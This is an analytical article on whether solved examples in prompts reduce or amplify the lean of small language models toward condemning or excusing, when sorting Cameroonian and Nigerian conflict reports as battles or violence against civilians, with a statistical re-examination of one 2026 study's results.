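# Do few-shot examples reduce or amplify normative bias in language model classifiers?

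## What in-context examples are, and what it means for errors to lean one way

Few-shot prompting gives a large language model a task by including solved examples in its prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Its uses include sorting documents into categories, such as complaints by topic, news stories by subject, or reports of violence by type. When the categories carry a moral or legal judgement, the direction of the errors matters as well as their number. A model that tends to label gun battles as attacks on civilians makes false accusations, while one with the opposite tendency wrongly excuses attacks. Normative bias is a tendency to make one of these kinds of error more than the other. Solved examples might reduce or increase it, and there is recent evidence of both. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) reports that one model, OLMo 2 7B, looked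 close to balanced when sorting conflict reports from Cameroon with three examples per category, but clearly skewed with five.

### From text generator to classifier

A language model computes a probability for each word, or fragment of a word, that could come next in a text. To use the model as a classifier, someone writes a prompt with the category names, the text to sort and a request for a label, then reads the result from the model's output probabilities or its written answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, read the probabilities of answer words such as "Yes" and "No" directly. Muki and Owolabi had the model write out a letter for the category, a confidence between 0 and 1, and six probabilities that should add up to 1.

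Muki and Owolabi's six categories come from ACLED, the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project, which employs trained researchers to code reports of political violence and protest around the world. The categories are violence against civilians (V), battles (B), explosions and remote violence (E), protests (P), riots (R) and strategic developments (S), a mixed class that includes arrests, looting and peace talks. Their zero-example prompt cast the model as an expert analyst, listed the six names with their letters and supplied the event. It didn't define the categories, so the model had to rely on its training to determine what counted as a "battle".

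A few-shot prompt opens with solved cases. One describes government troops engaging Boko Haram militants near Fotokol and killing several of them, followed by the answer, B, and a confidence of 0.91. The new event comes after the last solved case, and the model continues the pattern. In this process, called in-context learning, the model does the task from the instructions and examples in its prompt, and its weights, the numbers set by training, don't change. Fine-tuning does change the weights. Muki and Owolabi also fine-tuned two models on 81,104 African conflict events. Those models keep what they learned from one prompt to the next, whereas an in-context example affects only the response to the prompt that contains it.

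Even one example can make a model much more accurate. On a standard test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, Zhang and colleagues found that the model LLaMA-30B was 61% accurate with no examples, 93% with one and 96% with eight. But accuracy counts all mistakes the same, so it doesn't show which way the remaining mistakes lean.

Papers count examples in different ways. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which presented OpenAI's GPT-3 model, set the usual terms. "Zero-shot" means an instruction alone, "one-shot" means one demonstration, and "few-shot" means as many as fit into the prompt, typically 10 to 100 in total. Zhang and colleagues also count the total, so their "3-shot" prompt holds three examples. Muki and Owolabi count per category, and they have six categories, so their "3-shot" prompt holds 18 examples and their "5-shot" prompt holds 30.

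Three examples in total are too few to show every category in the conflict task even once. The largest prompt Zhang and colleagues tested has eight examples, less than half as many as the smaller few-shot prompt in the conflict study. A result about "going from three shots to five" in one paper may therefore have no counterpart in another, and comparisons between studies should use the total number of examples, the number per category, or preferably both.

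### What makes a label normative

Unlike filing a football story under business, confusing battles with violence against civilians can wrong the people involved, because each label implies something about their conduct. Muki and Owolabi explicitly define violence against civilians (V) as illegitimate violence against non-combatants, which international humanitarian law prohibits, and battles (B) as legitimate fighting between organised armed groups.

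Their legal basis is the principle of distinction, the first rule in the International Committee of the Red Cross's compilation of customary law. It requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and to attack only combatants. Muki and Owolabi argue that the two ACLED categories "map directly onto the legal boundary between lawful and unlawful uses of force". If so, mislabeling V as B makes a prohibited act look permitted, and mislabeling B as V does the reverse.

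A good objection to this is that a conflict database records what happened, not whether it was lawful. ACLED's codebook, for example, defines a battle as a violent interaction between two organised armed groups at a particular time and place. If civilians die in the crossfire, coders add them to the battle's fatality count and do not create a separate entry. Under the law, though, distinction is only the first of three tests. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), even an attack on a legitimate military target is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage, or if the attacker neglects feasible precautions. An event that ACLED codes as a battle can therefore include a war crime.

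ACLED's category of violence against civilians also differs from the legal one. ACLED's test is whether the victims were unarmed and unable to defend themselves or strike back. Prisoners executed by their captors pass this test, but the law protects them as captured fighters, not as civilians. Off-duty soldiers attacked at home also count as civilians for ACLED, though it is much less clear that the law would treat them that way. Some attacks on civilians fall outside the category. ACLED classes a landmine that kills a farmer under explosions, and a mob that assaults a villager under riots. ACLED does not present these categories as legal judgements, and it adds that its label "state forces" for an armed group "does not imply legitimacy".

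One solved example in Muki and Owolabi's prompt shows the gap. Soldiers fire at a building they believe holds separatists and injure a woman. The label is V, with a confidence of 0.89. A lawyer would want to know what the soldiers did to verify the target and whether their belief was reasonable, but the one-sentence report covers neither point.

Experimental evidence also suggests that recording facts and judging conduct are different activities. For *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues wrote four simple rule sets: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for apartment buildings and a comment policy for an online forum. Each rule depended on three factual features. One group of participants said only whether the features were present, and the researchers worked out from their answers whether the rule was broken. Another group saw the rule and judged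 directly whether the item violated it. Each setting had 2,000 items, and 20 people in each group assessed each item. The share of people whose answers amounted to "violation" differed between the groups by about 10 to 20 percentage points on average, and was usually higher in the factual group. Machine learning models trained on the factual labels also over-predicted violations.

The participants were crowd workers looking at clothes and dogs, so the gap may be a different size for trained conflict coders. The result still undercuts the assumption that a verdict follows automatically from a factual code, even when the rule depends only on those facts.

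The objection weakens the legal reading, but the direction of the errors is still meaningful, because a human rights group that receives the label "violence against civilians" will reasonably treat it as an allegation against somebody. A comparison with ACLED can measure whether a model departs from ACLED's coding more often in the accusing or the excusing direction, but not whether the model is right about the law.

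### Two error rates and their difference

Muki and Owolabi call the accusing error false illegitimation: the event was a battle and the model answered violence against civilians. The excusing error is false legitimation, where the event was violence against civilians and the model answered battle. Each has a rate, which takes as its base all events that truly belong to the category in question:

False illegitimation rate = (battles that the model labels V) ÷ (all true battles)

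False legitimation rate = (acts of violence against civilians that the model labels B) ÷ (all true acts of violence against civilians)

Legitimization bias difference = false illegitimation rate − false legitimation rate

The difference is measured in percentage points. A positive value means the model leans towards condemning, and a negative value means it leans towards excusing. For example, with no examples in the prompt, Gemma 3 4B misclassified 62 of 339 Cameroonian battles as violence against civilians and made no errors in the other direction, which gives +18.29. Muki and Owolabi prefer a difference to a ratio partly because a ratio doesn't work when one of the counts is zero, as it is here.

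A difference near zero is easy to misread as a sign of quality. Take three imaginary models, each of which sorts 100 battles and 100 acts of violence against civilians:

| Model | False illegitimation | False legitimation | Difference | Errors of these two kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | 20% | 0 | 40 |
| B | 1% | 1% | 0 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0% | +10 | 10 |

Models A and B have the same score, although A makes twenty times as many errors. Model C has the worst score but makes only a quarter as many errors as A. Most users would rather have C than A, unless they consider false accusations much worse than false excuses. The difference between the two error rates is useful only when both rates are reported with it.

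Equal error rates also do not imply equal numbers of errors. Suppose the events are 50 battles and 200 acts of violence against civilians, and both rates are again 20%. The model then makes 10 false accusations and 40 false excuses, although the difference between the rates is still zero.

The measure also leaves out who committed the violence. Muki and Owolabi describe a positive value as a sign of suspicion "against the actor", but no actor appears in the formula. If soldiers committed 50 of the 100 acts of violence against civilians and rebels committed the other 50, a model could label 20 of the soldiers' acts as battles and none of the rebels', and also mislabel 20 of the 100 battles. The difference would be zero, even though the model made errors in the soldiers' favor in 40% of their cases and made none in the rebels' favor.

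Muki and Owolabi measure the treatment of actors with separate statistics. One compares how often events with state and non-state actors receive a given label, and others compare the error rates for the two groups. The results can differ sharply from the legitimization bias difference. In Nigeria, one of their fine-tuned models, AfroConfliBERT, had a legitimization bias difference of less than one point, but it gave the violence label to state-actor events 30.7 percentage points less often than to non-state ones. This gap in labeling rates doesn't account for what the actors actually did, so part of it may reflect the events themselves.

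Six categories allow 30 kinds of confusion, and the difference uses only two of them. If a model labels the killing of a civilian as a strategic development, that also hides the abuse, but the false legitimation rate does not change.

### Three meanings of "calibration"

The word "calibration" turns up constantly in this literature, with three meanings that have little to do with each other.

Calibration in its oldest sense here, confidence calibration, is how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right. If a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and 70 are correct, it is overconfident. Zhang and colleagues sort predictions into ten bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. On the film reviews, the resulting calibration error rose from 0.083 with no examples to 0.163 with one, and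 was back at 0.080 with eight. Muki and Owolabi found their general-purpose models overconfident. Refitting the confidences to the observed accuracy cut the error score they used by an average of 27.7% in Cameroon and 17.2% in Nigeria.

Zhang and colleagues point out that other researchers use "calibration" for methods that aim to improve accuracy. These methods typically correct a label prior, which is a model's tendency to favour a label whatever text it receives. If a model favours V even when the prompt contains no event, researchers can estimate how strong that tendency is and adjust for it before choosing the label.

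Muki and Owolabi add the term "normative calibration" for the balance between false illegitimation and false legitimation. When they call calibration "remarkably fragile" between three and five examples per category, they mean this balance, not the accuracy of the models' confidences. The rise and fall that Zhang and colleagues found therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the conflict result.

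A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a model might classify 50 battles and 50 acts of violence against civilians, with a confidence of 0.8 each time. If it gets 80 right, its confidence matches its accuracy. But if all 20 mistakes are battles that it labels V, its legitimization bias difference is +40.

### Better separation or a moved line

A model's errors can change because it tells the classes apart better or because the line it draws between them has moved. Better separation makes both kinds of mistake rarer, while moving the line makes one kind rarer and the other more common. For example, if the model needs stronger signs of a civilian victim before it answers V, it mislabels fewer battles but labels more attacks on civilians as battles. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the standard terms from signal detection theory, calling the separation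 "sensitivity" and the position of the line the "criterion". Moving the line can by itself bring the legitimization bias difference to zero, even if the model is no better at recognising battles. Confidence scores are not enough to distinguish the two changes, because the usual measure of calibration error mixes the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with a general tendency towards bold or cautious responses, as Cacioli (2026) notes in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*. The closest evidence on prompts comes from refusals of unsafe requests, and it tests instructions rather than examples. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) compared 13 models and found that all of them refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering, while their ability to tell safe requests from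 unsafe ones changed less and in no consistent direction.

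## The conflict-monitoring study: results with no examples, three and five per category

Muki and Owolabi presented their study in 2026 at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness and accountability. For each model and prompt, they report how many battles the model condemned and how many attacks on civilians it excused. From these counts, readers can roughly tell whether examples helped a model separate the two categories or only changed which mistake it made.

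### Events, models and prompts

The test set contains about 1,000 events each from Cameroon and Nigeria. Many of the Cameroonian events involve the army, Boko Haram or the Ambazonian separatists of the English-speaking regions. For each event, the model read ACLED's note, a short description of what happened, and picked one of the six categories. Muki and Owolabi scored its answer against the category in ACLED's database. They treat that category as the gold standard because ACLED reviews its coding in several stages before publishing it each week.

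The text and the correct answer therefore come from the same organisation. A note by someone who has already decided that an event was a battle is probably easier to classify than a newspaper story, so the models might make more errors on news reports.

ACLED coded 362 of the Cameroonian events as violence against civilians and 339 as battles. It coded 273 of the Nigerian events as violence against civilians and 409 as battles. The remaining events, roughly 30% in each country, belong to the other four categories.

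Four of the six models are general-purpose: Llama 3.2 3B from Meta, Gemma 3 4B from Google, Mistral 7B from Mistral AI, and OLMo 2 7B from the Allen Institute for AI. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of weights. All four are small and open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The study doesn't include any of the large commercial models.

Muki and Owolabi fine-tuned the other two models on African conflict events. AfroConfliBERT is an encoder, a type of model that reads a text and outputs a category. It doesn't generate text, so it can't continue a pattern of solved examples and has no few-shot results. AfroConfliLLAMA does generate text, and they tested it with and without examples.

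The solved examples are clear cases from the Cameroonian and Nigerian data. The prompt with five examples per category keeps all 18 examples from the three-per-category prompt and adds 12 more. Every model chose the most probable continuation at each step, so changes between prompts don't come from random sampling, though other events or other examples could still have given different numbers.

Muki and Owolabi also tested, separately for each model and prompt, whether the gap between the two error rates was larger than chance would easily produce. Because each test covers only one prompt, the tests don't show whether the gap changed from one prompt to the next. The tests without examples cover both countries, while the few-shot tables cover only Cameroon.

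### The starting point without examples

Without examples, Gemma and Llama erred in only one direction. Gemma mislabeled 62 battles in Cameroon and 46 in Nigeria as attacks on civilians, and Llama mislabeled 35 and 25. Neither model labeled any of the 635 attacks on civilians as a battle.

Mistral and OLMo made both kinds of error, and their bias depended on the country. In Cameroon their bias differences were +3.06 and +2.47 percentage points. In Nigeria they were −0.37 and +0.49, which is as close to balanced as the fine-tuned models came.

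Muki and Owolabi list the 20 Nigerian events on which the models disagreed most. ACLED coded eleven of them as battles, and Gemma labeled all eleven as violence against civilians. In eight of those cases, Llama, Mistral and OLMo all gave the right answer. One was a militia attack on a security base in Dan Sadau that killed 12 security personnel. Gemma also chose violence against civilians for a similar case from Cameroon, in which soldiers ambushed separatists in Konye and injured one.

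These are one-sided attacks on armed people. ACLED counts ambushes of on-duty soldiers or armed militants as battles, but a prompt with only the category names doesn't include that rule. Definitions help with this kind of work. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four small open models sort political events into 15 categories. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives every category equal weight, rose from 0.457 with category names alone to 0.574 with short definitions, and to 0.633 when the prompt also included worked examples and rules for difficult cases. The order of the entries shouldn't matter, but reversing it in the fullest version of the prompt changed 21.2% of the predictions.

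Missing definitions can't fully explain Gemma's errors, though, because the other three general models were also given only the category names and still classified those eight Nigerian battles correctly.

Some of the condemning errors are also debatable. In Oron, gunmen killed a police orderly and abducted a judge and a driver. ACLED coded this as a battle, presumably because of the police orderly. Five of the six models, including both fine-tuned ones, called it violence against civilians, as plenty of human readers would.

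Across all six categories, the general models correctly classified about 58% to 70% of the Cameroonian events and 75% to 87% of the Nigerian ones. Only a small share of their errors came from confusing battles with attacks on civilians.

### Four different paths

The table gives the legitimization bias difference for Cameroon, in percentage points. Positive values are a lean towards condemning.

| Model | No examples | Three per category | Five per category | Path |
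| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +10.32 | +1.46 | −0.05 | Reduction |
| Gemma 3 4B | +18.29 | +4.00 | +8.10 | Reduction, then partial rebound |
| Mistral 7B | +3.06 | +9.16 | +10.34 | Immediate amplification |
| OLMo 2 7B | +2.47 | +1.58 | +10.38 | Late amplification |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | −0.54 | −1.05 | −0.48 | Near zero throughout |

The examples helped Llama most. Its lean almost disappeared with three examples per category and was gone with five. The value with five is slightly negative, but one more condemned battle would make it positive again.

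Gemma had the largest bias without examples, and three examples per category reduced it by more than three quarters. The bias then doubled between three and five examples per category. It was still less than half its original size, so someone who compared only the results with no examples and with five would conclude that examples reduce bias.

Mistral's difference tripled with three examples per category and rose slightly further with five. Because it already had a strong lean at three, it doesn't fit Muki and Owolabi's description of models that looked relatively stable at three examples and developed a growing lean at five.

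The most striking case is OLMo, whose lean was small enough to be chance with three examples per category (p = 0.187) but larger than any other model's with five (p < 0.001). A researcher who had tested OLMo only with the three-example prompt would have had good reason to think it balanced.

Muki and Owolabi suggest that the balance is fragile in larger models. Llama is the smallest of the four general models and the only one that ended up balanced. But Gemma is barely larger, and each model comes from a different developer and was trained on different data, so size is just one of many differences between them.

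### The error counts behind the differences

Each cell in the next table gives the number of excused attacks on civilians, then the number of condemned battles, then their sum.

| Model | No examples | Three per category | Five per category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 + 35 = 35 | 15 + 19 = 34 | 13 + 12 = 25 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 + 62 = 62 | 9 + 22 = 31 | 7 + 34 = 41 |
| Mistral 7B | 6 + 16 = 22 | 1 + 32 = 33 | 1 + 36 = 37 |
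| OLMo 2 7B | 6 + 14 = 20 | 6 + 11 = 17 | 3 + 38 = 41 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 3 + 1 = 4 | 7 + 3 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |

With three examples per category, Llama's bias difference fell by 86%, but it made only one fewer mistake. It mislabeled 16 fewer battles as attacks on civilians, while the number of attacks on civilians it mislabeled as battles rose from 0 to 15. Nearly all of the drop in bias therefore came from replacing one kind of error with the other. A human rights group searching the output for abuses would be worse off, because those 15 attacks are now labeled as battles.

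The step from three to five examples was better for Llama. Both kinds of error fell, and the total went from 34 to 25, as one would expect if the additional examples helped the model tell the categories apart. The bias difference hardly reflects this improvement, because it moved by only 1.5 points.

With three examples per category, Gemma condemned 40 fewer battles than with none and excused 9 more attacks, which halved its total of these two errors. That is an improvement unless excusing an attack is more than four times as bad as condemning a battle. With five examples per category, Gemma condemned 12 more battles than with three and excused 2 fewer attacks.

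Mistral changed in the opposite direction from Llama. With three examples per category, its condemned battles rose from 16 to 32, while its excused attacks fell from 6 to 1. OLMo barely changed with three examples, and its apparent improvement there amounts to three battles. With five, its condemned battles rose from 11 to 38 and its excused attacks fell from 6 to 3, leaving it with twice as many confusions in total as with no examples.

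The unequal sizes of these last two changes are compatible with a shift in the line between battles and attacks. If many battles lie close to the line and few attacks do, a small shift will cause models to mislabel many more battles as attacks while correcting only a few attacks mislabeled as battles. The counts can't prove that this happened, partly because an attack that a model no longer labels a battle may have moved to another wrong category.

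On this task, the four general models together made about as many confusions between the two categories with five examples per category (30 in total) as with none, but the number of excused attacks doubled. They made 139 confusions without examples, 115 with three per category and 144 with five. Condemned battles fell from 127 to 84 and then rose to 120, while excused attacks rose from 12 to 31 and then fell to 24.

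### What fine-tuning changed

Without examples, the fine-tuned models made far fewer errors than the others. In Cameroon, AfroConfliBERT labeled one attack as a battle and two battles as attacks, while AfroConfliLLAMA labeled three attacks as battles and one battle as an attack. In Nigeria, the two models made four and two such errors, respectively. The differences between the two kinds of error were all below one percentage point, and none was statistically significant. The two kinds were balanced because the models made hardly any errors of either kind.

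Other work on conflict data supports the lead in accuracy. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) compared nine models on 2,000 incidents from the Global Terrorism Database. ConfliBERT, an encoder trained on conflict texts, was 79.7% accurate after fine-tuning. Without examples, the best general model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reached 65.9%, and Gemma 2 9B reached only 31.1%.

But fine-tuning doesn't guarantee balanced errors. On Meher's full test set, ConfliBERT labeled about 12% of assassinations as armed assaults and only about 2% of armed assaults as assassinations. Armed assaults are more than three times as common as assassinations in that data, whereas the Cameroonian test set has similar numbers of battles and attacks on civilians. The even split in the Cameroonian data may have made balanced errors easier to achieve, or at least to observe.

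Muki and Owolabi describe in-context learning as a "refinement tool" for AfroConfliLLAMA because its difference moved closer to zero between three and five examples per category. However, the model made four confusions without examples and ten with each few-shot prompt. These counts are small, but they show no sign that a fine-tuned model benefits from examples.

A gap between state and non-state actors also remained after fine-tuning. In Nigeria, AfroConfliLLAMA gave the violence label to events with state actors 31.7 percentage points less often than to events with non-state actors. The gap was 30.7 points for AfroConfliBERT and 36.4 points for untuned Llama. In Cameroon, every model's gap was in the same direction, and AfroConfliLLAMA's was 11.6 points.

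A gap in labeling rates can't show different treatment "in identical tactical contexts", which is how Muki and Owolabi interpret these figures. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that even a perfect predictor has such a gap whenever the true rates differ between the groups. If ACLED coded 30% of state events and 60% of rebel events as violence, a model that copied ACLED without error would have a gap of 30 points. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) describes comparing labeling rates as a natural starting point where no objective labels exist, but this study has ACLED's labels for every event.

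Error rates that use those labels are better evidence, and they suggest a smaller problem. In Nigeria, AfroConfliLLAMA recognized real violence by state actors 6.6 percentage points less often than real violence by non-state actors (p = 0.026). For untuned Mistral, the gap was 22.5 points. In Cameroon, AfroConfliBERT erred in the opposite direction, falsely attributing violence to state actors 8.4 points more often than to non-state actors. The paper's appendix defines these measures by the label "battle", but its results section discusses a "violence" label. The few-shot tables don't break the errors down by actor, so they don't show whether examples widened or narrowed the gap between state and non-state actors.

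Fine-tuning made the models' labels more stable when the wording changed. Muki and Owolabi added phrases such as "unprovoked" or "using excessive force" to event descriptions and counted how often the label changed. In Nigeria, these phrases changed OLMo's label in 13 of 38 trials and Mistral's in 10. Of the fine-tuned models, AfroConfliBERT changed its label in 3 trials and AfroConfliLLAMA in 4. Neutral edits, such as swapping one weekday for another, changed OLMo's label once in 19 trials and never changed Mistral's. The Nigerian results deserve more weight than the paper's most dramatic figure, a 66.7% change rate for "violating human rights" in Cameroon, which is based on only six trials.

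Muki and Owolabi used an attribution method to estimate how much each word or symbol contributed to each of 20 AfroConfliBERT classifications. In 12 cases the most important item was a verb such as "killed" or "ambushed", and in the other 8 it was a punctuation mark. Part of the model's stability may come from the regular format of ACLED's notes rather than their meaning, in which case the model could do worse on texts from elsewhere.

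### Steering without removal

Muki and Owolabi conclude that in-context learning is not a general solution to bias. They call it a mechanism for "directional steering" that, without fine-tuning, risks amplifying the bias it is supposed to correct. The results for Mistral and OLMo support the warning about amplification. Llama's results clearly show a change in direction, with 15 excused attacks replacing 16 condemned battles and almost no change in the number of errors.

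The word "steering" overstates how much control the examples give a user. Muki and Owolabi gave all the models the same examples, which brought Llama to balance and pushed OLMo far away from it. A user could not have predicted from the results without examples which of the two effects to expect.

They also suggest that examples move the source of the bias from the model into the prompt. Consistent with this, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo started almost 16 points apart and ended within about two points of one another with five examples per category. But Llama ended at zero with the same prompt.

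## How far the change from three to five examples can be trusted

OLMo's lean towards condemning was not significant with three examples per category and was significant with five. Muki and Owolabi tested each prompt separately, not the change between them, so these results don't prove that the bias grew. Gelman (2005) pointed out in *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"* that one result can be significant and another not even when the gap between them is well within chance. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for authors and reviewers, describes inferring a difference from such results as a very common error.

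### Testing the change itself

The published error counts are enough for an approximate test of the change. The calculation here treats the runs as independent, as if each prompt had come with a fresh sample of events. Let p be the false illegitimation rate among the 339 battles and q the false legitimation rate among the 362 attacks on civilians. Then:

Standard error of a bias difference = √[p(1 − p)/339 + q(1 − q)/362]

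z = (later bias difference − earlier bias difference) ÷ √(earlier standard error² + later standard error²)

The standard error of OLMo's bias difference is 1.17 percentage points with three examples per category and 1.78 with five, which gives a standard error of 2.13 for the change between them. The bias difference rose by 8.79 points, and dividing that by 2.13 gives a z of about 4.1. Chance alone would produce a z beyond 2 in either direction about one time in twenty, and beyond 4 less than once in ten thousand.

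The table shows the same calculation for every model and step. Each cell gives the change in percentage points, then z.

| Model | None to three | Three to five | None to five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | −14.3 (−5.45) | +4.1 (1.72) | −10.2 (−3.70) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −8.9 (−3.82) | −1.5 (−0.70) | −10.4 (−4.79) |
| Mistral 7B | +6.1 (2.92) | +1.2 (0.50) | +7.3 (3.38) |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.9 (−0.51) | +8.8 (4.13) | +7.9 (3.62) |
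| AfroConfliLLAMA | −0.5 (−0.49) | +0.6 (0.45) | +0.1 (0.05) |

Only OLMo changed clearly from three to five examples. Gemma's apparent rebound has a 95% interval from −0.6 to +8.7 points, so the true change could be zero or twice the estimate. The changes in Mistral and Llama are well within noise. The evidence for the growing lean that Muki and Owolabi describe therefore comes only from OLMo.

The first 18 examples, by contrast, clearly changed Gemma, Llama and Mistral, moving two towards balance and one away from it. These three changes and OLMo's later one also pass a stricter threshold of about 2.7, which allows for running eight tests on the four general models. From no examples to five, bias changed clearly in all four models, falling in two and rising in two.

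### What a paired test would add

Every prompt was run on the same events, so treating the runs as independent wastes information. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference in score on each question and calculating the standard error from those differences. If some questions are hard under both conditions, their difficulty cancels out. The variance of the paired comparison equals the unpaired variance minus twice the covariance of the two sets of scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, reports that on a programming test with 164 questions, two models with about 50% accuracy have to differ by 11 percentage points to reach significance in an unpaired test, and by 8 in a paired one.

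For the conflict study, a paired test needs each event's label under both prompts. The paper gives only totals, but these limit the possible results. Gemma mislabelled 22 battles as attacks on civilians with three examples per category and 34 with five. If all 22 are among the 34, the extra examples added 12 errors of this kind and corrected none. If the attacks it mislabelled as battles overlap in the same way, z is 3.8 and the rebound is clear. If no event was mislabelled under both prompts, z is 1.7, which is too low to establish the rebound. The truth is probably nearer the first case, since a battle that looks like an attack on civilians under one prompt will often look like one under the other. The totals therefore don't prove Gemma's rebound, but they don't refute it either.

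The same limits are 4.0 and 5.7 for OLMo, so its rise is clear regardless of the overlap. For Llama they are −0.7 and −1.7. Mistral's value could reach 2.0 at most, and only if the whole change came from four battles, which are too few for this kind of test.

A paired test would not correct for similarities between notes. Notes about the same campaign in the same district probably resemble each other, so they carry less information than independent ones. Miller found that correcting for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard errors on one reading test. Conflict notes are unlikely to be that closely related, but if the correction doubled OLMo's standard error, z would drop to 2.1.

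### One set of examples per count

OLMo's rise reflects a real difference between these two prompts on events like these, but it is much less certain that the number of examples caused it. Muki and Owolabi used one fixed set of examples in one fixed order at each count, so the content of the examples changed along with their number.

Standard errors of the usual kind ignore this. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, splits the uncertainty of a score into parts, each with its own divisor. Leaving out the terms for models, temperature and interactions, the idea is:

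Variance of a score ≈ (variance between items ÷ number of items) + (variance between prompts ÷ number of prompts)

The conflict study has about 700 battles and attacks on civilians, so the error from sampling events is small. It uses only one prompt for each number of examples, so adding events would not reduce the error from the choice of prompt. In Messing's simulations, 95% confidence intervals that ignored the choice of prompt and of judging model contained the true value less often as the number of items grew.

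The second part may be small. When Messing tried four wordings of the instructions for a multiple-choice knowledge test, accuracy only ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. But replacing a whole set of solved cases is a bigger change than rewording instructions.

By a rough calculation, the OLMo result would be undermined if OLMo's bias difference varied with a standard deviation of 2.8 points between sets of examples of the same size. Adding that variation to both prompts, as if the two sets were independent draws, lowers z to just under 2. A standard deviation of 2.8 points doesn't seem far-fetched, given that the first 18 examples moved Mistral by 6.1.

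Researchers could measure this variation directly with a null test, a comparison in which the effect of interest is absent by design. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses one to measure how much two samples from the same model differ. The equivalent here would be to compare OLMo's bias under two different sets of three examples per category. If it differed by eight points, there would be little reason to attribute the jump from three to five to the number of examples.

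The study's deterministic decoding doesn't help with this problem and may exaggerate the jump. A model that always gives its most probable answer will answer "battle" whether its preference for that label is 51% or 99%. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, the model's probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Always taking the top answer removes the randomness in each response but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. OLMo's 27 additional condemned battles could likewise be events on which its preference changed a lot, or events near 50% on which it changed only slightly. The probabilities that the model computed for each label would distinguish the two. The probabilities it wrote in its answers are a poor substitute because they are generated text.

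### What else changed in the prompt

The step from no examples to three has a further problem, because Muki and Owolabi also changed the template. Their prompt without examples puts everything into a single user message. The few-shot prompt moves the analyst role and the category names into a system message, which holds standing instructions and comes before the user's message. The user's message opens with the solved cases and ends with the new event. The few-shot prompt also requires the six probabilities, which were optional in the first version.

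Any of these differences might have changed the bias. The study didn't test the new layout without examples, so the clear changes in Gemma, Llama and Mistral are effects of the whole few-shot prompt, and the share due to the examples is unknown.

The prompts with three and five examples per category use the same template. Both group the examples by category, starting with violence against civilians (V) and ending with strategic developments (S). The larger prompt therefore has 25 examples between the last V case and the new event, up from 15.

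Length could also matter if the longer prompt didn't fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The general models ran in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware. Its documentation gives a default window of 4,096 tokens, or word fragments, while an older version of its *FAQ* gives 2,048. By a rough count, the prompt has 3,000 tokens with five examples per category and about 2,000 with three. Under the older default, the longer prompt would not have fitted and the shorter one would barely have fitted. The study's list of settings doesn't include the window size. Nothing indicates that the models lost part of the prompt, but a log of token counts would rule it out.

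Each solved case also comes with a confidence and six probabilities. Muki and Owolabi give no source for these numbers, which appear to be made up. The confidences run from 0.77 to 0.96, so the solved cases include no low-confidence answers.

The made-up probabilities also favour V. In the 25 examples where V is the wrong answer, the probabilities for V add up to 1.17, while the corresponding sum for battles (B) is 0.64. A model that picked up on this would learn that V is the more likely alternative when a case is uncertain. But the smaller prompt also favours V, with sums of 0.72 and 0.38, so this might contribute to a general tendency to choose V but can't easily explain why OLMo changed between three and five examples. Each answer also gives the label before the probabilities, so the probabilities may have little influence on the label.

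### What the examples contain

Muki and Owolabi deliberately chose easy cases. They wanted examples that were correctly classified and scored low on their measure of ambiguity. Disagreement between models makes up 35% of that measure, low confidence 25%, differences in confidence between models 20%, and the wording of the event 20%. A low score therefore mostly means that the models already agreed and were confident.

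Such examples show what a typical battle or a typical attack on civilians looks like, but the bias depends on the cases in between. In one of the battle examples, security forces raided a separatist hideout in Kumba and killed three fighters. In an event from the test data, state forces killed two separatists in Kumbo, but ACLED coded it as violence against civilians. Presumably the full record indicates that the two couldn't fight back. None of the 30 examples shows how being unable to fight back would change the label, and the Kumba raid might lead a model to call the Kumbo killings a battle.

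In all five examples of violence against civilians, the perpetrators are soldiers, police or other security forces. None involves Boko Haram or the separatists, and none is an abduction. Yet five of the 20 Cameroonian events on which the models disagreed most are abductions by those groups, and ACLED coded all five as violence against civilians. State forces also take part in all five battle examples, so their presence alone doesn't separate the two categories. Still, the examples might make a model more likely to apply the violence label to soldiers' actions than to rebels'. That could even be an improvement, since without examples the models gave that label less often to events with state actors. Muki and Owolabi could settle this by breaking down the few-shot errors by actor, because they sampled equal numbers of events with state and non-state actors.

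The larger prompt adds only a fourth and fifth example to each category. For violence against civilians, the first three examples are a shooting, a lethal raid, and a beating with detention. In the fourth, police torture detainees, and in the fifth, soldiers loot homes and assault residents. These additions may widen the category from physical attacks on civilians to almost any abuse by armed people.

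The fifth example also introduces looting, which ACLED files under strategic developments when organized armed groups do it without other violence. V is the right label for this example because it includes an assault, but a model could easily associate the label with the looting. None of the strategic developments in the prompt involves looting, so no example corrects that impression. Even with no examples, all four general models made this mistake in two Cameroonian cases, labeling militants' looting of food or houses as violence against civilians.

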